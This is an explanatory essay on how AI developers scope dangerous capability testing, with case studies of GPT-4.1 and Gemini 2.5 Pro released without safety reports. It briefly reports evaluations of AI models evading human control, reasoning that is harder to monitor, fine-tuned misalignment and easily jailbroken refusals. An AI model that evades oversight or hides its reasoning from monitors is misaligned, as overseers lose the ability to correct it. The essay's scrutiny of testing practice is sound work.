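# When AI Developers Decide a Release Does Not Need Dangerous Capability Assessment

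## How dangerous capability assessment works and how a release is left out of it

Dangerous capability assessment is the testing of an AI model to find out whether it could substantially help cause severe harm, for example through biological weapons, cyberattacks or automated AI research. The companies that build frontier models (loosely, the most capable models of their time) do most of this testing themselves, under policies they also write, usually called safety frameworks. A framework sets out which models the company tests, what it tests them for, and what it does with the results. Examples include Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). At least 12 companies had published or announced a framework by November 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, a review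 of the science by international experts. Many of the measures in these frameworks are voluntary.

The developer's own staff usually decide whether a release needs dangerous capability tests (the scope determination), based on the written condition in the developer's framework (the scope trigger). If they decide that a release is out of scope, it can reach the public with a reduced set of tests or none.

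### What developers test for

The frameworks cover many of the same risks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most of them concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyber capabilities, and models acting autonomously. Several developers added sections on manipulation or misalignment during 2025. The frameworks agree much less on how often to test and what thresholds to set.

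A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous capability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", for each area it tracks. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High when it gives novices, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, enough help to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI compares this help with what the same novice could do with the tools of 2021, so a model can reach High while adding nothing to what rival models already offer. A model reaches Critical when it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or could carry out the whole cycle of making a biological threat by itself once someone connects it to the right equipment. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model. At Critical in this area, it commits to halting development until it has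 specified adequate safeguards. The thresholds concern harm on the scale of thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Anthropic set nearly the same threshold for known weapons in version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026 (the policy had reached version 3.4 by July). The threshold is the ability to "significantly help" people with a background such as an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophe.

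No test directly measures "significantly", so people have to judge whether a set of results meets that standard. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They found that thresholds often use words like "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a measurable condition.

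### Cheap tests and expensive ones

The assessments that take the least work are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that a computer can score. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, estimates in its guide to current practice, *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), that a mostly automated assessment takes days. OpenAI calls its automated tests Scalable Evaluations and sets in advance the scores that would indicate a model may have reached a threshold. However, a benchmark measures only a proxy for dangerous capability. A model may answer questions about laboratory work very well and still be of little use to a beginner in the laboratory.

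Expert red-teaming more closely resembles real misuse. Specialists act as attackers and try to extract dangerous help from the model, or let it attack a realistic target. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that this testing takes from a few days to a couple of weeks for a model near a threshold, and longer if the first findings are worrying. Testers also have to make sure they are measuring ability, because a model trained to refuse dangerous questions will do badly on a test of them, and attackers may later find a way past the refusals. OpenAI therefore commits to testing a version that hardly ever refuses, with the best tools available, and it still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

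OpenAI's assessment of GPT-6 Astra in 2026 needed both automated and expert-led tests. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, an automated test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score doesn't show how far the ability extends beyond the test, and OpenAI was also worried about contamination, the possibility that test material may have entered the training data. It therefore built a new test set from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. In separate expert-led tests against a hardened browser and operating system, Astra found previously unknown flaws and chained them into an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host machine. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. That threshold concerns attacks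 on well-defended systems, so a benchmark of known flaws could hardly have been enough to support this conclusion.

The most expensive method is the uplift trial, which compares how well people do a risky task with and without the model's help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports one run in a physical laboratory. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to work with either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which ran without the usual safety classifiers. The participants worked on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received safety training and an introduction to using AI models, but no protocols or guidance at the bench.

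Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core sequence, against five of the 76 with the internet but no AI models. With only nine successes in total, the estimate of the models' effect is very imprecise. The 95% interval runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to more than two and a half times it. People with AI models tended to get further through the intermediate steps, and a pooled analysis that the researchers added afterwards suggests about 1.4 times the success rate on a typical task, though its range also includes no effect. The trial is therefore decent evidence against a dramatic effect from the models of mid-2025, but weak evidence about smaller effects.

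The trial was also slow. Its last session took place in August 2025 and the paper came out in February 2026, by which time the developers had newer models. A trial done on a computer needs no laboratory, but it can still be slow. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), ten participants from non-scientific backgrounds worked on written and multiple-choice tasks over two months. The Frontier Model Forum doubts that uplift trials are feasible, or even informative, for every model. It suggests running them periodically and carrying the results over to representative models.

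### The order of decisions

The tests are one stage in a longer process. At OpenAI, under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, it runs like this:

1. Staff settle whether the release is in scope, which depends on whether it has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards do not already address.
2. If it is, they run the full suite of automated tests and compile the results into an internal Capabilities Report.
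3. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, reads the report. It can find that the model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive" such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory study. The company's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations.
4. OpenAI publishes information about the results for "major deployments".

(A successor to version 2 was in preparation in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), but in September OpenAI still judged Astra by the version 2 thresholds.)

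If OpenAI judges a release out of scope, the framework requires none of the later steps. The Safety Advisory Group gets no Capabilities Report, nobody has to determine whether the model crossed a threshold, and no safeguards that depend on the answer apply. The quality of the thresholds and tests therefore makes no difference for that release. OpenAI sends ambiguous cases to the group for a ruling on scope, but staff need not send it a release they consider plainly out of scope.

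A scope determination is a forecast of what the tests would find. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers set a floor of training computation and skip assessment for models below it, unless a model has a specialised ability, as one trained mainly on biological sequences might. Developers also typically skip assessment for models they expect to stay well below the frontier on general reasoning benchmarks, and the Forum counts this early screening as sufficient evidence of lower risk. That is often reasonable, since general ability and dangerous ability tend to rise together, but a wrong forecast is hard to catch because the developer hasn't run the tests that would expose it.

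Instead of running a full assessment or none, developers can run a few benchmarks on the new release and compare its scores with those of a reference model they have already assessed. The comparison supports skipping a full assessment if the new model scores below a reference model that was safe without safeguards, or if it roughly matches one that needed safeguards and the new model will have the same ones. The Frontier Model Forum names two situations where the comparison becomes unreliable. First, when a model is close to a capability threshold, a small benchmark gain may reflect a real increase in dangerous capability. Second, standard benchmarks may miss some new abilities, such as operating a computer or reasoning at length, so a model can score below its reference model and still need further assessment.

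### Missing tests and missing reports

Outsiders see little of this process directly. Their main source is the system card (some developers call it a model card), the report on testing and safety that a developer publishes with a model. A full card covers many topics. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary of the card for GPT-6 Astra, gives the model's cybersecurity level and the protections added because of it. It also covers resistance to misuse and behaviour in simulated work, and reports that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

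A release without a card may or may not have been tested for dangerous capabilities. The developer may have run no such tests, run only the quick automated ones and left out the experts, or run everything and either chosen not to publish the results or not yet published them. OpenAI's framework allows for testing without publication, because it requires an internal Capabilities Report for every covered model but commits OpenAI to publish only for major deployments. A covered release that OpenAI does not consider major could therefore go through the whole process without any public record and without breaching the framework. A card may also describe a model's ordinary safety testing at length but contain no dangerous capability results for that model.

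Newer documents add other kinds of reports and evaluations. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework separates the formal Model Report from the system card and provides for "lighter-touch" evaluations, which OpenAI may run from time to time when it releases an updated model. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic committed to a Risk Report every three to six months covering all its publicly deployed models. The research organisation GovAI notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that these reports and system cards both describe threats, test results and safeguards, but that the reports also assess the overall risk. Information about a release may therefore appear months later, in a document that also covers other models.

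The wording of the frameworks is another obstacle to checking a developer's conduct. Stelling and colleagues gave the 12 frameworks they studied a median score of 18%, with Anthropic's the highest at 34%, and concluded that vague commitments make it hard to determine whether a company has kept them. They scored only what the companies had put in writing, so actual practice may be better or worse.

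### Why there is a limit at all

The main argument against testing every release, which would be the simpler policy, is the amount of work involved. OpenAI says it relies on automated tests with only periodic deeper checks because it can now develop and release better models more often, as advances in reasoning yield new abilities with less training. Many releases are just updates to an existing model or cheaper versions of it. If specialists spent a couple of weeks on each, there would soon be too few of them, and most of their effort would go into models that resemble the last one.

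Testing more often can also lower the quality of the tests. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month interval in its policy ended (Anthropic, 2026). It said the delay had produced better evaluations, and it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Anthropic had an interest in justifying its missed deadline, but the claim is plausible because drawing out everything a model can do takes time. The company has since suggested that a single analysis might cover a broad category of models, so that each release would not need a new one.

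The cost argument gets weaker as models improve. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that doing so took more subjective assessments than it would like. Harder assessments cost more, which is a reason to do fewer, but they are harder because the models are closer to the threshold, where a mistaken exemption does the most damage. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may prefer to assess too many models, since missing a dangerous capability is worse than running an unnecessary test.

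Some limit is therefore defensible, and the dispute is over the grounds for placing a particular release outside it. Developers have used five in practice. A developer may hold that the model is not a frontier model, so rules written for the frontier do not apply. It may call the release experimental and postpone the documentation until general release. It may describe the model as an incremental update, too small an advance on its predecessor to need new tests. For a smaller model, or one made by distillation (training it on a larger model's outputs to give it part of that model's ability), the developer may rely on the larger model's tests, reasoning that the new model is unlikely to be more dangerous. It may also argue that a new model, whatever its size, adds no dangerous capability beyond those of a model already assessed. Four of these grounds rest on an estimate of capability that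 a test could confirm or refute. The exception is the experimental label, which describes the release rather than what the model can do.

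## GPT-4.1: "not a frontier model"

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025, along with two smaller versions, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano. At first only software developers could use them, through OpenAI's API (the interface that lets other programs send requests to a model). The launch post, *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, presented the models as better than their predecessor, GPT-4o, "across the board", with the largest gains in coding and following instructions. They could read up to a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once, compared with 128,000 for GPT-4o. A long appendix gave test results for academic knowledge, coding, instruction following, long documents, images and the use of outside tools, but had no category for safety.

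OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. *Tests Suggest OpenAI’s GPT-4.1 Is Less Aligned Than GPT-4o*, a newsletter article, reports that OpenAI said the model didn't need one because it wasn't a "frontier" model. When a reporter for CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing* asked the company to clarify its policy, a spokesperson pointed to the clause in the Preparedness Framework that sets out which releases the framework covers, and to voluntary commitments that OpenAI and other leading labs had made through the White House in 2023.

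### What counted as frontier

The 2023 commitments, as OpenAI published them, include a promise to report on every significant new public release. The reports are supposed to cover safety evaluations, including those for dangerous capabilities where publication is responsible. But the promise applies only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the examples of that frontier include GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2. If the frontier is fixed at those models, GPT-4.1 almost certainly exceeded it. If it moves with each release, as the word "current" suggests, GPT-4.1 fell short, because OpenAI's own reasoning models beat it on several tests of general ability.

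The natural reading is probably that the bar rises, but that reading exempts most of the industry. A company whose newest model was less capable than a rival's would not have to report on it, however dangerous the model was.

OpenAI had not applied such a strict standard to its earlier releases. On 15 April, the day after GPT-4.1 came out, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said OpenAI would keep publishing findings "with each frontier model release". It listed the releases for which the company had already done so: GPT-4o, o1, Operator, o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5. The list includes o3-mini, a small reasoning model that trailed the older o1 on some of OpenAI's own tests, and GPT-4o, which GPT-4.1 had just outperformed.

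Because the frontier moves, a model as capable as GPT-4o could count as a frontier model in 2024 but not a year later. This argument is weaker for GPT-4.5, which was only two months old when GPT-4.1 launched. In the GPT-4.1 launch post, OpenAI announced that it would switch off GPT-4.5 in the API on 14 July 2025, because GPT-4.1 offered "improved or similar performance on many key capabilities" at much lower cost. Developers who replaced GPT-4.5 with GPT-4.1 moved from a model with published dangerous capability findings to one without any.

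Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, had a narrower complaint about the company's earlier promise to test fine-tuned models (existing models that a developer has trained further). In a post on X quoted by CyberScoop, Adler wrote that people could reasonably disagree about whether such tests were needed, and that dropping a commitment was better than keeping it and not following it. But Adler wanted OpenAI to be clearer that it had backed away from this one. The timing gives the complaint some force, because the clause that the spokesperson cited to explain the release comes from version 2 of the framework, which is dated 15 April, a day after the release. OpenAI may well have been working to the new text already, but nobody outside the company could have known its terms when GPT-4.1 was released.

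### What OpenAI published in May

On 14 May 2025, OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT. Plus, Pro and Team subscribers could select it from a menu, and GPT-4.1 mini replaced GPT-4o mini. Free users also got the mini model once they had used up their GPT-4o allowance, according to Neowin's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT following user demand* (2025).

On the same day, OpenAI opened its Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page of safety scores for its models. The hub covered harmful content, jailbreaks (prompts built to get past a model's refusals), hallucinations, and whether a model obeys the right instructions when they conflict, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI introduces safety evaluations hub for AI model performance tracking* (2025). These tests measure how a model responds to requests, not how much it could help someone make a pathogen or break into a network if it complied.

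GPT-4.1's safety scores were uneven. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* (2025) reports that the model scored 0.99 for avoiding unsafe answers in the refusal tests and 0.96 against human-written jailbreaks. On StrongReject, an academic set of jailbreaks, it scored only 0.23, below o3 and GPT-4o mini.

The StrongReject score is indirectly relevant to dangerous capability. A developer can argue that a release is safe because the model lacks a dangerous ability or because safeguards keep people from using that ability. Because GPT-4.1's refusals were so easy to defeat, its safety depended more on the model lacking dangerous abilities, and the hub had no results on whether it lacked them.

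### What outside testers found

SplxAI, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, compared GPT-4.1 with GPT-4o soon after the launch. Its researchers set up a financial adviser chatbot with 11 security directives, using a prompt they had already written for GPT-4o. They ran more than 1,000 simulated cases across 11 categories, such as data leakage, hallucination and harmful content. CyberScoop reported that GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic and allow intentional misuse.

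OpenAI had warned developers that GPT-4.1 takes instructions more literally and needs more explicit prompts, so some of the difference may come from using a prompt made for another model. SplxAI tested this by adding OpenAI's recommended wording to the old prompt, but that didn't help, and in some cases the error rate went up. A new prompt written from scratch following OpenAI's advice gave better results, but it took the team four to five hours to write and was almost 1,400 words long. Dominik Jurinčić, one of the researchers, thought many businesses would upgrade to GPT-4.1 because OpenAI marketed it as a kind of successor to GPT-4o. A firm without security specialists would probably keep using its old prompt.

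The finding is useful for anyone building a customer-service bot. But a threefold ratio is little guide to absolute risk unless one knows how often GPT-4o failed, and SplxAI sells this kind of testing. More importantly for the question of scope, getting a financial-advice chatbot to go off topic does not show that the model can cause mass harm.

The same limit applies to the work on fine-tuning. *Tests Suggest OpenAI’s GPT-4.1 Is Less Aligned Than GPT-4o* describes independent evaluations, including experiments that fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, in which the model seemed less aligned than its predecessor. Misalignment of this kind concerns what a model is inclined to do. It could make a dangerous ability worse, since the model may then cause harm without a malicious user, but it is not evidence that the ability exists. Outsiders were therefore testing for problems that OpenAI's framework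 would mostly not have examined even if it had covered GPT-4.1.

### The clause on testing scope

The scope test in section 3.2 of the Preparedness Framework is the one outlined earlier: a "plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold whose risks no existing Safeguards Report addresses. (A Safeguards Report is an internal document that sets out the protections planned for a model and the evidence that they work.)

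The word "frontier" appears only in the examples that follow this test, where frontier models are one of four kinds of covered deployment. So even if GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, that alone would not put it out of scope. OpenAI would also have to hold that the model had no plausible chance of reaching a threshold. The framework gives no figure for "plausible", so a chance of one in a hundred might or might not qualify.

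The condition about Safeguards Reports can hardly have mattered in April 2025. OpenAI introduced these reports in version 2, and wrote there that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, weren't yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology and cybersecurity. So there was presumably no earlier High model whose safeguards could have covered GPT-4.1, and the exemption had to rest on the forecast that GPT-4.1 would stay below High.

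The framework's first example of a covered deployment is every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release externally, and it names o1 and o3 as instances without defining the term. OpenAI's launch post allows a comparison with o1 and several other models, in per cent:

| Test | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing problems in real software) | 54.6 | 33.2 | 38.0 | 41.0 | 49.3 |
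| SWE-Lancer (freelance coding jobs, by value) | 35.1 | 32.6 | 37.3 | 32.1 | 18.0 |
| Aider polyglot, whole files (coding exercises) | 51.6 | 30.7 | not given | 64.6 | 66.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 66.3 | 46.0 | 69.5 | 75.7 | 77.2 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 48.1 | 13.1 | 36.7 | 74.3 | 87.3 |

The reasoning models were clearly ahead in science and mathematics, but in coding the order depended on the test. GPT-4.1 had the best score of the five models on SWE-bench Verified, trailed both reasoning models on the Aider exercises, and came just behind GPT-4.5 on SWE-Lancer. It did not lead the industry, however. The Decoder pointed out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that OpenAI left out of its comparison, reportedly reached 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Within days OpenAI had also released o3 and o4-mini, with a system card covering both. "Not frontier"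 was therefore a fair description of GPT-4.1's general ability, but a more doubtful one of its coding.

Another example covers agentic systems, which carry out tasks on their own, if they substantially advance "the capability frontier". OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as considerably more effective at powering agents. But GPT-4.1 would fit this example only on a generous reading, because it is a model on which developers build agents rather than an agentic system itself, and it beat o3-mini by only 5.3 points on the coding test where it did best.

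The framework also covers a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as allowing customers to fine-tune it, releasing its weights or adding major features, if the change means the existing reports on that model no longer reasonably apply. Adding GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT could count, because it made the model available to people who would never write a program to call an API, and OpenAI's High threshold in biology concerns beginners with a basic technical background. But anyone determined to misuse GPT-4.1 could already have signed up as a developer. The provision also presupposes an existing report, and OpenAI has published none for GPT-4.1.

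### "Unexpectedly significant" gains

The remaining example, which covers incremental updates and distilled models "with unexpectedly significant increases in capability", fits GPT-4.1 best. GPT-4.1 scored 21.4 points higher than GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified and 35 points higher on AIME.

Some of the gains in the table are smaller than they look. The gap on GPQA is 20 points, but OpenAI notes that it used a different method to extract answers and that GPT-4o would have scored about 54% under the same method, which cuts the gain to around 12 points. On SWE-Lancer the gain was only 2.5 points. Still, the overall improvement is hard to call insignificant, and OpenAI itself described GPT-4.1 as "a significant step forward in the practical application of AI".

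The increase may not have been unexpected, since OpenAI set out to make a model that was better at coding and trained it for some of the specific skills on which it improved. If "unexpectedly" means beyond what the developer forecast, a large planned gain doesn't trigger this example, while a smaller unplanned one might. That seems wrong for a safety rule, because a planned increase in a dangerous ability does just as much harm. The general "plausible chance" test would still apply to a planned gain, but a reader who relied on the examples alone could miss that.

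Footnote 6 adds a presumption for derived models. If OpenAI has found a model to be below High and then distils, fine-tunes or quantizes it (quantizing means storing its numbers at lower precision to make it cheaper to run), the new version will "ordinarily not require additional safety measures". The presumption does not apply when there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. It is unclear whether "safety measures" include testing. If they do, the footnote is partly circular, because the presumption excuses OpenAI from running the tests that would reveal a significant increase. General benchmarks can still provide a reason to look further, however, and for GPT-4.1 they arguably did.

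It isn't clear that the footnote applies to GPT-4.1. CyberScoop treats GPT-4.1 as a fine-tuned model, but OpenAI's launch post calls the three models a new series and doesn't identify any model they were built from. They had more recent knowledge than GPT-4o and could read about eight times as much text. These differences suggest at least substantial further training, but they don't show which model, if any, OpenAI started from. If it started from GPT-4o, it could have relied on its findings for that model, though whether capabilities had increased would still matter. If OpenAI trained GPT-4.1 from scratch, there was no assessed original to rely on.

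The clause's last provision addresses such doubts by having the Safety Advisory Group make "the final determination" in ambiguous cases, whereas on safeguards the group only makes recommendations. GPT-4.1 seems to be a good candidate for such a ruling, but the spokesperson's reply, as reported by CyberScoop, quoted policy passages without mentioning one. OpenAI commits to documenting the group's decisions and reasoning, and its employees can request a summary of the test results and recommendations, but the public has no such right for a release that OpenAI considers out of scope.

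### Was the exemption justified?

The argument from stronger models is a good one for biology. OpenAI had concluded that none of its models posed severe biological risks, even without safeguards. GPT-4.1 scored lower than o1 and o3-mini on GPQA, a test of science knowledge, and was worse at mathematical reasoning. If those models were below the High threshold, GPT-4.1 very likely was too.

It is weaker for the two areas where programming skill matters. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. In AI self-improvement, a model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. A model that fixes real software better than o1 or o3-mini could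 conceivably be ahead of them on either measure. I still think GPT-4.1 is unlikely to have reached High, because it failed nearly half of the SWE-bench tasks and scored below the reasoning models on the Aider exercises.

The scope clause depends on what a model can do, regardless of how many people use it. Wide use does matter for publication, because OpenAI promises to release its findings for "major deployments". GPT-4.1 replaced GPT-4.5 in the API and then went into ChatGPT, which would seem to be a major deployment by any ordinary standard. GPT-4.1 mini probably reached more people than the full version, and it was also a large advance on GPT-4o mini, scoring 65.0% on GPQA against 40.2%. OpenAI can reply that the promise concerns findings under the framework, and that an exempt model has none to publish.

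Checking would have taken modest effort, perhaps a few days of automated tests. OpenAI may have run such tests on GPT-4.1 and not published the results. Either way, it could have published a short statement that named o1 or o3-mini as the reference model, compared the two models' scores on cybersecurity and research tasks, and explained why GPT-4.1's coding gain was no cause for concern. Outsiders could then have judged the forecast. OpenAI gave them only the label "not a frontier model" and a reference to the policy, so they could not verify the exemption, though it was probably right about the risk.

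### The clause since then

GPT-4.1 has since left ChatGPT, where OpenAI scheduled its retirement for 13 February 2026. OpenAI used the scope clause again in 2026 for GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a smaller version of a model it had tested. When it published a separate framework for its legal duties that May, it described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

OpenAI announced in August that it would rewrite its safety rules because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mostly covers monitoring, alignment and security during training, but it adds one new scope trigger. OpenAI now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools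 for models "of Sol capability or higher" (Sol is another OpenAI model). Naming a reference model is more concrete than asking whether a threshold is plausibly within reach, although OpenAI still has to decide which models are as capable as Sol.

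## Gemini 2.5 Pro: "experimental"

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, three weeks before GPT-4.1, without publishing a model card or safety results. Google said this was because the release was experimental. It could not have used the argument OpenAI made for GPT-4.1, because it had announced that Gemini 2.5 Pro led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", and it later described the model as its most advanced for complex tasks.

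Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, gave this explanation to TechCrunch on 3 April. According to TIME's account of the interview, Doshi said that Google had already run safety tests, and that an experimental rollout was meant to release a model in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it. Doshi also said that Google would publish the model card at the production launch.

The rollout was already broad by the time of the interview. Days earlier, Google had opened the model to all of its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions, and posted on X that it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap".

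The label therefore described Google's plans for the model, not what the model could do or how many people could use it. By Doshi's account, Google would have had to publish a model card on 25 March if it had called the same model a production release.

### From no card to 17 pages

On 16 April, 22 days after the release, Google published the first card and began offering the model as a "preview". Press reports disagree about the card's length, which was six pages according to *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) and eight according to TIME. Either is plausible for a card without a dangerous capability section, because that section starts after seven pages in a later version.

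The reports agree that the first model card said little about safety. TIME found only a brief section on safety tests. Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the documentation "meager". He complained that it left out key results, such as those of red-teaming for bioweapon instructions.

On 28 April Google replaced the card with a 17-page version that included the dangerous capability results. It revised the document again on 9 May to cover an updated model. That revision, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), gives these results for the model released in March:

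| Area | Result | Capability threshold reached? |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | More detailed and accurate answers than earlier models, but no consistent help through the key bottleneck steps | No |
| Cybersecurity | Solved 21 of 48 challenges on a new, more realistic benchmark, including 4 of the 12 hard ones | No, but it reached the alert threshold for helping attackers |
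| AI research | Average of 0.73 on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks scored against a good human solution | No for full automation, "likely no" for speeding up research |
| Deceptive alignment (the ability to evade human control) | Solved 2 of 5 stealth challenges and 2 of 11 on awareness of its own situation | No |

Google calls its capability thresholds critical capability levels, and it sets an alert threshold below each one as an early warning. A model reaches the cyber level in question if it can help enough with high-impact attacks to cut their cost to a tenth or less of what it would be with 2024 AI tools. Google judged that revisions of the model in the next few months might reach this level. It said it was preparing a response plan, with more frequent testing and faster work on safeguards.

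So the missing report did not hide a model above a critical level. But Google took 34 days to tell the public about a significant jump in the hacking ability of a model that anyone could already use for free.

A footnote in the May revision also weakens the case for waiting. In it, Google renamed the model it had called "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" to "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)". The April card for the preview had therefore described the same model that Google released as an experiment in March. Google seems to have changed only the label, whereas a company might reasonably postpone a report if it expected to change the model before launch.

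### What Google tested before the release

Google said that it had tested the model before release and that only the report was late. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) quotes a spokesperson as saying that "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations" had preceded the release. According to the model card, development evaluations are automated and human checks that run throughout training and afterwards. Assurance evaluations are standard safety tests by staff outside the development team, largely on whether the model follows Google's content policies.

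The card treats dangerous capability tests as a separate exercise under the Frontier Safety Framework and gives no dates for them. Google's statement would therefore be true whether it ran them before 25 March or in April. Bankston saw two possible explanations for the thin first card: Google had not finished its safety testing, or it had adopted a policy of holding back results until a model reached all users. Doshi's account is closer to the second.

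Google may also have thought that it did not need new results before the release. It wrote in the card that its evaluations of Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach any critical level. Google sets its alert thresholds low enough, in its view, that if one model stays below them, any model built before the next regular round of tests will stay below the critical level. This approach fits the framework then in force, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, which states an intention to evaluate the most powerful models "regularly", and also any that might show an exceptional increase in capabilities.

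Gemini 2.5 Pro passed an alert threshold without reaching the level above it, so the safety margin held. But the method assumes fairly smooth progress between rounds of testing, and a model that leads the industry by "meaningful margins" is the kind most likely to break that assumption. A prudent developer would want the new results before release, even if it expected them to be reassuring.

Outsiders also could not easily check the Gemini 2.0 Pro results that the card uses for comparison. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists no card for that model and explains in a footnote that Google released it "as an experimental model only". If a card is not due until the production launch, a model that stays experimental does not need one.

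When Google updated Gemini 2.5 Pro in May, it again relied on earlier results, using those from March for three of the four areas. It reran part of the testing in the fourth, cyber, because the March model had reached the alert threshold there. The new version solved 22 of the 48 challenges. This was also a reduced assessment, but Google gave a reason based on capability and published it with the supporting scores within days of the release, so readers could challenge the reasoning in a way they could not when the reason was that a model was "experimental".

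### The UK institute got the model afterwards

Google had given earlier generations of Gemini to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In April 2025, Google did not answer Fortune's questions about whether the institute or its American counterpart had received Gemini 2.5 Pro. The updated model card mentioned external testers but did not name them.

Google answered in August, five months after the release. A spokesperson told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute and with outside experts, including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But Google also said the institute had received the model only after 25 March, so the institute's work could have informed later safeguards and versions but not the decision to release.

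### Whether Google kept its promises

In an open letter on 29 August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Google and other companies had signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The campaign group PauseAI organised the letter, and the signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary. Google replied that it was fulfilling the commitments.

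Three of the Seoul promises are relevant to this case. The companies agreed to assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it. They agreed to "provide public transparency on the implementation" of their safety evaluations, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. They also agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments take part in the assessment.

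The lawmakers asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025). They also wanted Google to publish reports on a set timetable and name its external testers. Their definition suits the purpose of the promise much better than Google's "experimental" label does, because someone looking for help with a cyberattack can use an experimental model as easily as a finished one, and Google cannot undo that help by revising the model later.

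Google has a better defence on the promise of transparency, which sets no deadline. The company did publish its results, and in more detail than many developers do. It could also point out that other companies had been late, such as OpenAI, which took 22 days to publish a safety report on its deep research tool that February. That makes the delay less unusual, but a report published after millions of people have started using a model comes too late to help them decide whether to rely on it.

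Google has not said when it ran the dangerous capability tests, so it is unclear whether it kept the promise to assess risks before deployment. If it ran them after 25 March, it would have to argue in its defence that the Gemini 2.0 results counted as an assessment of Gemini 2.5.

Google did worst on its promise to explain the role of outsiders. Reporters asked it direct questions in April, which it did not answer until August. PauseAI's background paper, *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, distinguishes between a violation of the "spirit" of the first promise and an explicit violation of this one. PauseAI was campaigning for binding regulation, but the distinction is fair.

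The 2023 White House commitments leave less room to argue over labels such as "experimental". Google could hardly claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro fell short of the industry's frontier, and making a model available to every free user is a public release even if the company calls it experimental.

### When Google must assess a model now

In version 3.1 of the framework, dated 17 April 2026, Google DeepMind has since committed to a full dangerous capability assessment before the first external deployment of a new frontier model. It makes an exception for "low-risk" deployments, defined as small, private releases to particular outside groups, such as a few trusted testers. A model open to every free user would not qualify, even if Google labelled it "experimental". For releases that do qualify, the responsible governance body still has to accept the remaining risk.

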